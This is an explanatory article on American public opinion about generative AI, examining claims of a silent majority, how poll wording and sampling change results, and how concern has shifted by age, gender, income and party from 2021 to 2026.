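# Public opinion on generative AI and the belief in a silent majority

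## What each side means by a silent majority

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Polling firms have asked the public about such tools since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although many of their questions mention only "AI", a broader term that also covers technologies such as voice assistants and driverless cars. In these polls, Americans have grown warier of AI while using it more. This has let both supporters and critics of generative AI say that most people agree with them and that their opponents are just louder.

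Supporters argue that if so many people choose to use generative AI, the angry posts about it must come from a few. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article about the gap between use and opinion, reports that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to the market analysis firm Sensor Tower, and that Gemini had 950 million in July. Jason Zada, whose studio Secret Level worked on an AI-generated Christmas advertisement for Coca-Cola, gave a similar answer to the ad's critics. "The haters on the internet are the loudest," Zada said in VnExpress' *Coca-Cola slammed again for 'soulless' AI-generated Christmas ad*. He said many of those who had complained the year before were creative workers afraid for their jobs, whereas "average people really enjoyed it".

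Critics cite polls and add that companies are pushing AI on people, most of whom never asked for it. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, lists about two dozen polls taken between 2021 and 2026 in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* and concludes that "Americans remain unconvinced." Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, makes the complaint about pressure more bluntly in a passage quoted in *The People Do Not Yearn For Automation* (Nielsen, 2026). He describes an industry that rushes to "put AI everywhere" and whose members then "sit around wondering why everyone hates them".

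### The phrase and the claims inside it

Neither Zada nor Public Citizen uses the words "silent majority" in these statements, but both express the idea that made the phrase famous in American politics. By September 1969 only 35% of Americans supported President Richard Nixon's policies in the Vietnam War, according to *The Great Silent Majority*, an encyclopedia entry. On 15 October opponents of the war held the Moratorium, a day of protest in towns and cities across the country. Nixon responded in a televised speech on 3 November, in which he appealed to "the great silent majority of my fellow Americans". Milestone Documents' *Richard M. Nixon* explains that the president meant people who supported his policy but, unlike the protesters, did not speak up.

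Thousands of letters arrived in response, according to the Nixon Library's *Silent Majority*, and DocsTeach's *Silent Majority Speech Reading Copy* gives a Gallup result in which Nixon's approval rating rose from around 50% to 77%. It is harder to say whether a silent majority had existed on 2 November. The letters don't settle the question, since they came from people who felt moved to write. The 77% can't be compared directly with the 35%, because approving of a president is broader than approving of a war policy. A rise in the polls also looks much the same whether a speech changed people's minds or drew out those who already agreed.

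Nixon's phrase "silent majority" combines three claims. The first is that most people hold a certain view, and the second is that they seldom say so in public. The third, which usually goes unstated, is that their silence makes other people think the view is rarer than it is.

Each claim can be true without the others. Most residents of a town may be content with the rubbish collection and never mention it, but if everyone knows they are content, the majority is silent and nobody has misjudged it. Or a majority may complain loudly about the buses while the bus company's directors believe the complaints come from a few unreasonable people.

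These claims need different kinds of evidence. A claim about size needs a representative survey of the population that asks about the specific view. To test for silence, a researcher has to compare what people think with what they say, for instance by asking the same respondents for their opinion and whether they have voiced it at work or online. Counting hostile posts is not enough to show that a majority is silent, since a vocal group can also be large. To test for misjudgement, a researcher has to compare people's estimates of how many others hold the view with the share who do, in the same population and on the same question.

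Public Citizen's polls address only the question of size. Zada claims both size and silence, and cites as support that the advertisement "tested really well". Few public statements go as far as *The Majority AI View*, by the technology writer Dash (2025), which makes all three claims about workers in the tech industry.

### Measuring opinion, and beliefs about opinion

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people think or do, as distinct from a person's own view. For example, someone who dislikes office birthday parties may suppose that the rest of the office loves them, and that second-order belief may well be wrong. When the polling company YouGov asked the journalist Taylor Lorenz to guess how many Americans had never used AI, her first inclination was "maybe 60%", but she began to doubt it when she remembered how fast ChatGPT had grown. In the survey itself, 81% of respondents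 said they had used AI at some point, after reading examples that included voice assistants, so at most 19% had never used it.

A guess about what "most people" do depends on the guesser's reference group, the people they have in mind when they make it. A cyclist and a lorry driver will give different answers about how most people get to work, and each may be right about the people they meet. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several leading AI companies were surprised to hear of the public's negative opinions. It quotes Rahul Vohra, head of a company that makes an AI email assistant, as saying of the poor polling, "We don't really see that." If Vohra was thinking of people who use an AI email assistant, he may have been right about them.

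A survey replaces the reference group with a sample, and how the pollster gets that sample matters a great deal. A school that wants to know what its pupils think of the lunches can draw fifty names at random from the full register. This is a probability sample, and the random draw lets a statistician estimate how far the result is likely to be from the answer the whole school would give. If the school instead asks for volunteers to stay behind and talk about lunch, it gets an opt-in sample, and the volunteers may differ from the other pupils in unknown ways. Axios got an opt-in sample when it invited its readers to write in about generative AI. *Readers share mixed feelings on generative AI* quotes one reader who was "honestly boggled that anyone uses it" and another who used it "all the time" in retirement to plan trips. Such letters are good evidence of the range of opinion, but not of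 how many people hold each view.

Even people in a perfect sample can give misleading answers. Social desirability bias is the tendency of people to answer surveys in ways that make them look good, as patients do when a dentist asks how often they floss. With AI, the direction of this bias is hard to predict. An employee whose manager values AI has reason to overstate how much they use it, while an illustrator whose customers despise AI has reason to understate their use.

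In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group misjudge what the others think, often because private views go unspoken. For example, when a lecturer asks for questions and no one raises a hand, each baffled student concludes that everyone else has followed. Kim, in *The Quiet AI Dissenters*, describes something close to this in companies that have told their staff to use AI. Reluctant employees put on "a brave face", and colleagues take them for enthusiasts. The blogger bengunn, in *Most People Do Not Like AI*, describes one such firm from the inside, where team members mock the executives' enthusiasm for AI only in a group text, off the company network. Those team members know one another's views well enough, so any pluralistic ignorance would be between teams, or between staff and management. Two personal accounts cannot establish how common it is.

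The false consensus effect tends to work the other way, by making people feel that others share their view. People who hold a view tend to give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who reject it. For example, coffee drinkers might estimate that 80% of adults drink coffee, while tea drinkers might estimate 60%. The effect is the 20-point gap between the two estimates. It doesn't depend on the true figure, so it can appear when both groups guess too high, when both guess too low, or when one of them is right.

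The last of these ideas ties silence to misjudgement. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann set out the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are outnumbered speak less, making their view look rarer still. As You On AI's *Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann* summarises the theory, people continually gauge the climate of opinion with what she called a "quasi-statistical sense", and fear of isolation keeps them quiet when that climate seems hostile. At a family dinner, for example, two relatives praise a film. A third, who hated it, says nothing. A fourth, who also hated it, counts two votes to none and keeps quiet too, though the table is evenly split. The spiral is a hypothesis, but because it starts from what people believe about the numbers, it could in principle silence a majority.

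### Using AI, approving of it, wanting it restricted

Much of the disagreement over who has the majority comes from counting different things. StationLM's *The a16z Show*, a page of quotations from the podcast of the investment firm a16z, quotes the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen making the supporters' argument. Voters who answer polls about AI are in "a total panic", he says, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI". Economists use "revealed preferences" to mean what people's choices, rather than their words, show they want. O'Malley's *How AI has made my life better* likewise cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users as a sign that the tools are useful.

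That inference is sound if it is only about usefulness. People who return to a free tool every week presumably get something from it, unless an employer is making them use it. But a choice reveals a preference only among the options the chooser had. A woman who drives to work every day shows that she prefers driving to taking the bus, but not whether she likes what traffic has done to her street or how she would vote on a lower speed limit. Using a tool, approving of it and wanting it restricted are separate, and one person can do all three without contradiction.

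The polls that critics cite most often are about restricting AI. In a Gallup survey from September 2025, which Public Citizen puts first on its list, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Pew Research Center finds that half of US adults now use a chatbot, according to *Media Monitor*. If both figures are right, at least nine in ten chatbot users want rules, so the 97% cannot be a measure of hostility to chatbots. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, on the same list, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it, so critics and supporters could each cite a majority from the same survey.

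"Use" can also mean different things. Besides the 81% of Americans who had ever used AI, YouGov reports 48% who used it weekly and 18% who used it daily, so whether most Americans "use AI" depends on how often someone must use it to count. Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, makes the same point about Generation Z with Gallup's figures for 2026. Of that generation, 81% use AI at least rarely, but that includes 31% who use it only monthly or every few months. Critics can apply a stricter test and count only people who pay. Fewer than 3.3% of Microsoft's paid commercial seats include a paid subscription to Copilot, its AI assistant. Plagiarism Today's *Something That Gives Me Hope with AI* (2026) cites that figure as encouraging. ChatGPT's billion monthly users live all over the world and make up roughly one person in eight, so their number is weak evidence of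 what most Americans want.

### Inside a public relations office

Public relations staff are a useful case because their job requires them to know what the public thinks. In *The AI perception bubble*, Axios warns that they may get stuck in "a pro-AI bubble", because AI is so common among their colleagues and executives that they overlook the scepticism outside. Axios compares the 80% of PR professionals who use generative AI in their work with the half of US consumers who prefer to give their business to brands that keep it out of consumer-facing messages, advertising and content.

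The 80% comes from the "State of PR" report by Muck Rack, a company that sells software to the PR trade. A summary by the Public Relations Society of America, *Long Hours, Fewer Reporter Responses, AI Optimization* (2026), repeats the figure without a sample size. For the previous year's edition, Muck Rack surveyed 1,089 people, mainly by email, and kept 911 responses after removing duplicates, spam and careless answers (Muck Rack, *AI and Automation Are Top Priorities for PR Professionals*, 2025). In a separate survey of 564 PR professionals in December 2025, again mainly by email, Muck Rack (2026) found that 76% used generative AI and 7% neither used it nor planned to. The similar results support each other up to a point, but both probably rest on people who chose to answer an email from a company that calls itself an "AI communications platform". If such people are unusually comfortable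 with AI, both figures will be too high.

The other half of the comparison comes from the research firm Gartner, which surveyed 1,539 US consumers in October 2025. In *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI* (2026), "brands that use GenAI" means brands that use it in their messages, advertising and content for consumers. A company that used ChatGPT only for accounting would not count. The 50% in the title is just short of a majority.

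So the two figures do not conflict. One describes what PR staff do at work and the other what shoppers would like to see from brands, and a publicist who polishes press releases with ChatGPT may avoid AI-made advertising as a shopper. But in a team of ten, where about eight use the tools, an employee could mistakenly infer that those eight approve of them and that the public feels the same way. Muck Rack found opinion among PR professionals to be mixed: 82% said generative AI improves the quality of their work, yet more than three in four worried that heavy use could keep the next generation from learning the basics of the trade. Gartner's result is evidence against assuming that the public feels as the office does.

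Neither company asked PR staff to guess what consumers prefer, so the surveys did not measure whether the staff were mistaken. Axios inferred the bubble from the staff's surroundings, which is plausible. Critics of AI may be misled by their surroundings too. Most posts about AI on Bear, the blogging platform where bengunn writes, are hostile to it, and a reader who took Bear as representative of the public could overestimate opposition to AI.

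## How wording and sampling change the size of the majority

A nurse might save an hour a week by having ChatGPT draft her letters and also fear that her son will lose his job to AI. When a pollster asks what she thinks of AI, she has to decide what "AI" covers and whether the question is about her own life or the country. Then she weighs the saved hour against her son's prospects and picks the closest answer on the list. The pollster counts her with the others who picked it, often merges "very" with "somewhat", and weights the results so the sample matches the adult population. A different list of answers can put her in a different group even though her opinion hasn't changed.

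Polls on AI differ in whether they offer a middle answer. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents asked whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited or more concerned can answer "equally". The survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) includes the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a five-point scale with a midpoint. The telephone interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered only "more good than harm" or "more harm than good". In the Ipsos poll covered by ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 99% of respondents chose good or bad.

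Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared these five surveys for the website Our World in Data. All of them use probability samples. Quinnipiac dialled random landline and mobile numbers, while the others surveyed online panels that had recruited members at random, mostly by post.

| Survey (2026) | Question, in short | Answers offered | Sample | Negative | Middle | Positive |
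|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | More concerned than excited; more excited than concerned; equally both | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup with Bentley University, May | Does AI do more harm or more good? | More harm; more good; equal amounts | 3,270 | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | What impact will AI have on the US over ten years? | Very or somewhat negative; equal; somewhat or very positive | 1,320 | 39% | 35% | 18% |
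| Quinnipiac University, March | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | More harm; more good | 1,397 | 55% | none | 34% |
| ABC News with Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | Degrees of good and bad, up to "extremely" | 2,545 | 57% | none | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but the negative share ranges from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%. Sampling error cannot explain gaps that wide. The margin of error is 1.8 percentage points for Pew, 2 for the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll, 3.3 for Quinnipiac and about 3.5 for Annenberg. Timing is not the main reason either, because Pew and Annenberg were both interviewing in late June, and one found a positive share twice as large as the other's.

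### Where the middle answer goes

Pew and Quinnipiac found similar negative shares (52% and 55%) but different positive shares (9% and 34%). Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, and people can dread something they expect to do them good, such as an operation. The gap in positive shares therefore doesn't show that the 37% in Pew's middle are mostly supporters who avoided saying so.

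Gallup's question is closer to Quinnipiac's, since both compare harm with good. Quinnipiac offered no "equal" answer, and its share choosing harm was 16 points higher and its share choosing good 25 points higher. This suggests that the people who chose Gallup's middle answer lean both ways, with somewhat more leaning towards good. But Quinnipiac also asked about daily life and polled by telephone, so the missing middle answer may not explain the whole difference. A clean test would ask two random halves of a sample the same question and offer the middle answer to only one half.

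In early March 2026, an NBC News poll asked 1,000 registered voters two questions about AI (The Washington Times, 2026). When asked to compare AI's costs and benefits, 57% said the costs were greater and 34% said the benefits were, leaving 9% on neither side. When asked for their view of AI, 46% were negative and 26% favourable, leaving 28% on neither side. Critics had a majority only on the first question, although the same people answered both.

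Either side can also claim a majority by counting people in the middle as its own. From Gallup's survey, supporters of AI could accurately cite the 61% of Americans who did not say that it does more harm than good, and critics could just as accurately cite the 91% who did not say that it does more good than harm.

Most people in the middle are probably both excited and concerned rather than indifferent. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents must have been both. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61% agreed that they felt anxious and 48% that they were excited, so at least 9% felt both. Only 18% told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all. If Pew's respondents were similar,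 at most about half of those who answered "equally" could have been indifferent.

### Direction and strength

Pew's question measures the direction of people's feelings but not their strength. Someone who is slightly more worried than excited counts the same as someone who would ban AI. Gallup's question works the same way.

The ABC News poll did measure how strongly people held their views. In it, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, including 17% who called it "extremely" bad, while 2% called it "extremely" good. Americans with milder views split evenly, with about 40% of all respondents on each side, so the critics' 15-point lead comes entirely from people who chose the strongest answers.

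Critics of AI are a majority in three of the five surveys, but strong critics are a minority in every survey that measured strength of opinion. Among Annenberg's respondents, 21% expected a "very negative" impact on the country, and 38% of Quinnipiac's were "very concerned". The share giving the strongest answer was closer to half on more specific subjects. In the Annenberg surveys, 45% expected a very negative effect on privacy and data security, and 44% strongly opposed new data centres in their area. Strong supporters are much rarer. Only 8% of Annenberg's respondents expected a very positive impact, and 6% of Quinnipiac's were very excited.

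Headlines tend to lose the distinction between mild dislike and hatred. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) covers the NBC News poll in which 46% of voters had a negative view of AI. "Hate" is a strong word for that result, since the figure does not separate the two.

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. A month later, 33% said in an ABC News poll that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely, as many people are about a house fire.

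### What people take "AI" to mean

Quinnipiac's interviewers began by defining AI as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". That steers people towards tools like ChatGPT. Pew's 2026 question has no definition, so respondents supply their own.

Pew did define AI when it first asked the question, in November 2021. That survey asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Roser compares it with the latest survey. Concern led excitement by about two to one in the first and leads by more than five to one in the latest. The new wording might have caused part of the change, but probably not much. In December 2022, when Pew first used it, 38% were more concerned than excited, compared with 37% a year earlier. By August 2023 the share who were more concerned had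 jumped to 52%, with no further change in the question. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 15% when the wording changed, so the wording may have had a small effect.

Differences in what people take "AI" to mean might also explain why two 2025 polls of Americans got such different results. Ipsos found them split 42% to 41% on whether AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks", while Pew found 50% more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults and had an AI interviewer ask them what they had pictured. Most had thought of generative AI tools, but others had thought of fitness trackers, search algorithms or medical devices.

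In these interviews, people who considered only AI's effects on individuals were more positive than those who also considered its effects on society, such as on jobs or privacy. Among the first group, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the second group, who made up 36% of those interviewed, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The phrase "products and services" suggests things a person buys or uses, so it plausibly leads people to think of their own experience.

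This explains part of the gap between Ipsos and Pew. Even the people thinking about society were far less negative than Pew's sample, so the rest must come from something else, such as the middle answer or the emphasis on feelings. Second Raven did not reproduce the even split. 50% of its respondents agreed with the statement and only 20% disagreed, so its sample or answer options may have differed from Ipsos's. It is also unclear from the interviews which came first, because people who already like AI may find their own use of it easier to bring to mind.

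"AI" can be ambiguous even within one industry. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2025* (2025), an international survey, 53% were comfortable with AI being used to target advertisements, while 62% wanted humans to create the ads they see on social platforms. A question about "AI in advertising" could get a favorable or unfavorable answer depending on whether respondents thought of targeting ads or creating them.

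Other polls also find people more negative about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In the ABC News poll, Americans called AI bad for society by 57% to 42% but good for them personally by 50% to 49%. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) cites another Pew report with an equally large shift: 40% expected a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, against 31% and 23% for their own lives. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* also reports that people are more divided over the effects on themselves. But when Quinnipiac asked about respondents' "day-to-day lives", 55% still expected more harm than good.

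### Why opt-in polls can mislead

Roser excluded opt-in polls from the comparison, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Careless answers can produce an error like that. Suppose that 3% of people hold a view, and that 100 of a poll's 1,000 respondents click at random to collect a reward. About 50 of them will say they hold the view, along with 27 of the 900 careful respondents, so the poll will report nearly 8%. If the public were evenly divided, the random clicks would not change the result. The error is therefore worst for rare views. It could badly distort a figure like the 2% who call AI "extremely good" but would affect a 57–42 split less.

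Weighting by age or education does not correct for other differences between volunteers and the public, such as how much they like computers. Even so, opt-in polls do not always produce results favorable to AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an opt-in survey of 1,128 US adults, 36% said AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, 25% said the reverse, 20% called them about equal, and 19% did not know.

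### An online study that found optimism

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano reached a much more positive result in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI will bring catastrophe). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that the researchers recruited 402 US residents in June 2023 through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and had half of them talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. Most participants rejected statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and somewhat more agreed with the positive statements. The researchers concluded that the public was generally positive about AI's effects on their own lives and on society.

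The date does not explain the difference. Pew surveyed Americans about two months later and found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned.

The study's sample may have made its results more favourable to AI. People who do online studies for money are probably at ease with computers, and the study found that those more familiar with technology viewed AI more favourably. Annenberg's 2026 survey gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% expected a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one, while among non-users 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Even a sample made up entirely of heavy users would have looked evenly divided on Annenberg's question rather than optimistic.

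The wording of the questions explains more of the result, at least for the rejection of doom. Someone can disagree that AI is "very bad" and still think it does more harm than good. In the ABC News poll, more than four in five Americans did not call AI extremely bad for society, but a majority called it bad. If the pollsters had asked only whether AI was extremely bad, they could have reported that most Americans reject that view.

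That argument does not cover the participants' agreement with positive statements. Both the sample and the wording may have affected that agreement, since the wording let people agree with both hopes and fears instead of choosing between them. A researcher could separate the two effects by putting Pew's question to people on Prolific, or the study's statements to a probability sample. The study is good evidence that its participants did not expect catastrophe, but weak evidence that the public was optimistic in 2023.

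### Which results survive

All five broad questions in the comparison show the negative lean that, according to Roser's title, appears "no matter how you ask". Other questions, including some from the same surveys, give different results.

Medicine is the clearest exception. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about over its two surveys, medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists. In the spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on it and 16% a negative one. On health care more generally, Quinnipiac found a near tie, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% more good than harm.

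Questions that make people think of science can also get more favorable answers. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. In the same survey, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so many respondents must have expected both.

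Packing two ideas into each answer can also produce a tie. In Gallup's *AI*, 49% called AI the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% called it very different from earlier technology and a threat to humans and society. Neither answer fits someone who considers AI harmful but nothing new. The even split does not mean the public is neutral. In the same survey, 64% planned to resist using AI for as long as possible.

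The negative lean on broad questions is solid because it appears in five probability samples with different answer options. The imbalance in strength is also solid, with far more people at the critical extreme than at the enthusiastic one. Whether critics are a majority depends on the question. They are when Quinnipiac makes people choose between harm and good, but not when Gallup lets them say "equal". The size of the positive minority varies even more, more than quadrupling between Pew's question and the ABC News one. Supporters do not reach a majority on any of the five broad questions. They come closest when people judge AI's effect on themselves, and they pass 50% on medical research.

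## How American opinion has moved since 2021

In 2021 the most common answer to Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life was that people felt equally concerned and excited. Two years later about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and that share has hardly moved since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the results of all six surveys:

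| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 percentage points over the whole period, 14 of them between December 2022 and August 2023. In those eight months, the middle group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. Sampling error could explain the differences among the later results.

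Pew carried out the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and what people heard about AI in early 2023 may have caused the jump in concern. But hearing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people worry. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Pew's respondents who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33% while concern was jumping, then climbed to 48% by February 2026 while concern stayed level. By then, people who had heard a lot were about as likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on society as people who had heard a little (39% and 41%).

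In Pew's October 2026 survey, 88% of invited panel members took part. Counting people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it lowers the response rate to 3%, according to Park (2026), in *Methodology*. People willing to answer surveys for years might feel differently about technology from those who are not, even after weighting. That would distort the level of concern more than the trend, provided the panel is off by a similar amount each year.

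### Young adults catch up

The total has stayed level since 2023 partly because two age groups moved in opposite directions. These are Pew's figures for people who are more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
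| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, the group in Pew's headline, and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. In 2024, concern was 20 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. By 2026, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Excitement among under-30s fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

Many young adults have probably changed their minds since 2024. That year 39% of under-30s were concerned, and in 2026 Pew found 55%. Turnover in the age group is probably too slow to explain the rise. About a sixth of the 2024 group had turned 30 by 2026, and new adults had taken their place. Even if all the newcomers were concerned, and the share among the rest had stayed at 39%, the total would have reached only 49%.

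Expected job losses are one likely reason. The share of under-30s who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults it rose from 64% to 71%, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses (from 69% to 72%), even though their general concern fell by 9 points over the same two years. Some of them may expect to retire before AI affects their own jobs.

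These changes can leave people with outdated beliefs about what others think. In 2022, only 29% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, so it was correct to think that young people were relatively relaxed about it. Anyone who still thinks so will underestimate how many young adults are now worried.

### New worries in 2026

Answers to general questions about AI changed little during 2026. Quinnipiac University asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm fell from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times.

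Answers to more specific questions have become more negative. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp rises in the shares who expect AI to have a negative impact on the environment and on schools over the next 20 years. Young adults accounted for much of the rise in both concerns. More people also worried that AI was moving too fast.

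The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found a similar change in concern about AI's environmental impact. In September 2026, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, attribute much of that increase to Democrats, while Pew points to young people. The two accounts can both be true, since young Americans lean Democratic and many of the newly worried may be young Democrats.

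Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, have probably made the issue more concrete. People who never think about a chatbot's electricity use may notice these buildings on their way to work. Most existing data centres are in urban areas, but companies plan to put most new ones in rural areas. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) found that the public also worries about data centres' effect on electricity prices, power cuts and water supplies. Views of data centres have become more negative since January, according to *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), though many people are still unsure about or unfamiliar with them.

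Specific worries can grow while general concern stays level, because Pew's main question does not measure how concerned people are. Someone who was already "more concerned than excited" in 2023 because of jobs can start worrying about water and schools too and still give the same answer.

### Differences by gender, race and income

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have over the next 20 years, first on society and then on them personally. People could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", so the shares below do not add up to 100%.

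| Group | Society: positive | Society: negative | Themselves: positive | Themselves: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 16% | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Men | 22% | 36% | 29% | 27% |
| Women | 11% | 43% | 17% | 33% |
| White | 15% | 43% | 21% | 33% |
| Black | 15% | 35% | 20% | 26% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 36% | 23% | 26% |
| Asian | 30% | 24% | 41% | 20% |
| Ages 18–29 | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
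| Ages 30–49 | 17% | 39% | 26% | 30% |
| Ages 50–64 | 18% | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| Ages 65 and over | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |
| Lower income | 14% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| Middle income | 16% | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| Upper income | 23% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| Republicans and leaners | 19% | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Democrats and leaners | 14% | 43% | 21% | 33% |

No group has a majority on either side. Adults under 30 come closest, with 48% expecting a negative impact on society. ("Leaners" are independents who say they lean towards a party.)

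Women who expect AI to harm society outnumber those who expect it to benefit society by about four to one, while the ratio among men is less than two to one. Women are also more likely than men to say that AI is advancing too quickly (68% to 58%). Unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain these differences, because women are now almost as likely as men to use chatbots, though fewer women use them daily.

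Asian Americans are the most favourable group in the table. Twice as many expect AI to help them personally as expect it to harm them. Gottfried and colleagues found that this difference from other groups persisted after accounting for gender, age, income and education, so Asian Americans' higher education and income alone can't explain it. The figures cover only English speakers. The margin of error for this group is 5.6 points, so the lead of optimists over pessimists about AI's effect on society (30% to 24%) could be due to chance.

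Pew's tables divide people by income rather than education. Upper-income Americans, in families making more than about $155,600 a year for a household of three, are twice as likely as lower-income Americans to expect AI to affect them positively. In the upper-income group, 34% expect to gain from AI and 24% expect to lose. An executive whose friends are mostly in that group would therefore meet more optimists than pessimists, even though pessimists are more common in the whole population.

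Some of the age difference comes from how willing people are to give an opinion. Among people aged 65 and over, 21% were not sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of those under 30. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group expected a negative impact, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. The oldest group was also the most concerned when Pew asked about feelings in June, so their lower share of negative answers doesn't mean they are relaxed about AI.

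### How far apart the parties are

Democrats are 6 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm society, a smaller gap than the one between the youngest and oldest adults. The parties differ much more on other questions. In AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a slightly wider gap in an opt-in poll for The Economist that month, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

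The dates might explain some of this, since Pew's survey was seven months earlier. The subject may matter too. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Republicans asked about the pace of AI may think of his position, while a question about the next 20 years has less to do with any politician. Even so, a majority of Republicans disagreed with his position.

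Trust has changed along party lines. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, that share had fallen to 61%, while the share of Democrats had risen 20 points to 74%. Much of this shift probably reflects opinions of who is in charge rather than of AI. But a gap has also opened over whether American businesses will develop AI responsibly. The parties hardly differed on this two years ago, and now 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence that they will.

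### Four sets of beliefs about the economy

Party labels leave out the reasons for people's preferences. Two Democrats may both worry about AI, one because she expects employers to replace their staff with it and the other because he thinks retraining will come too late, and they could easily disagree about a law.

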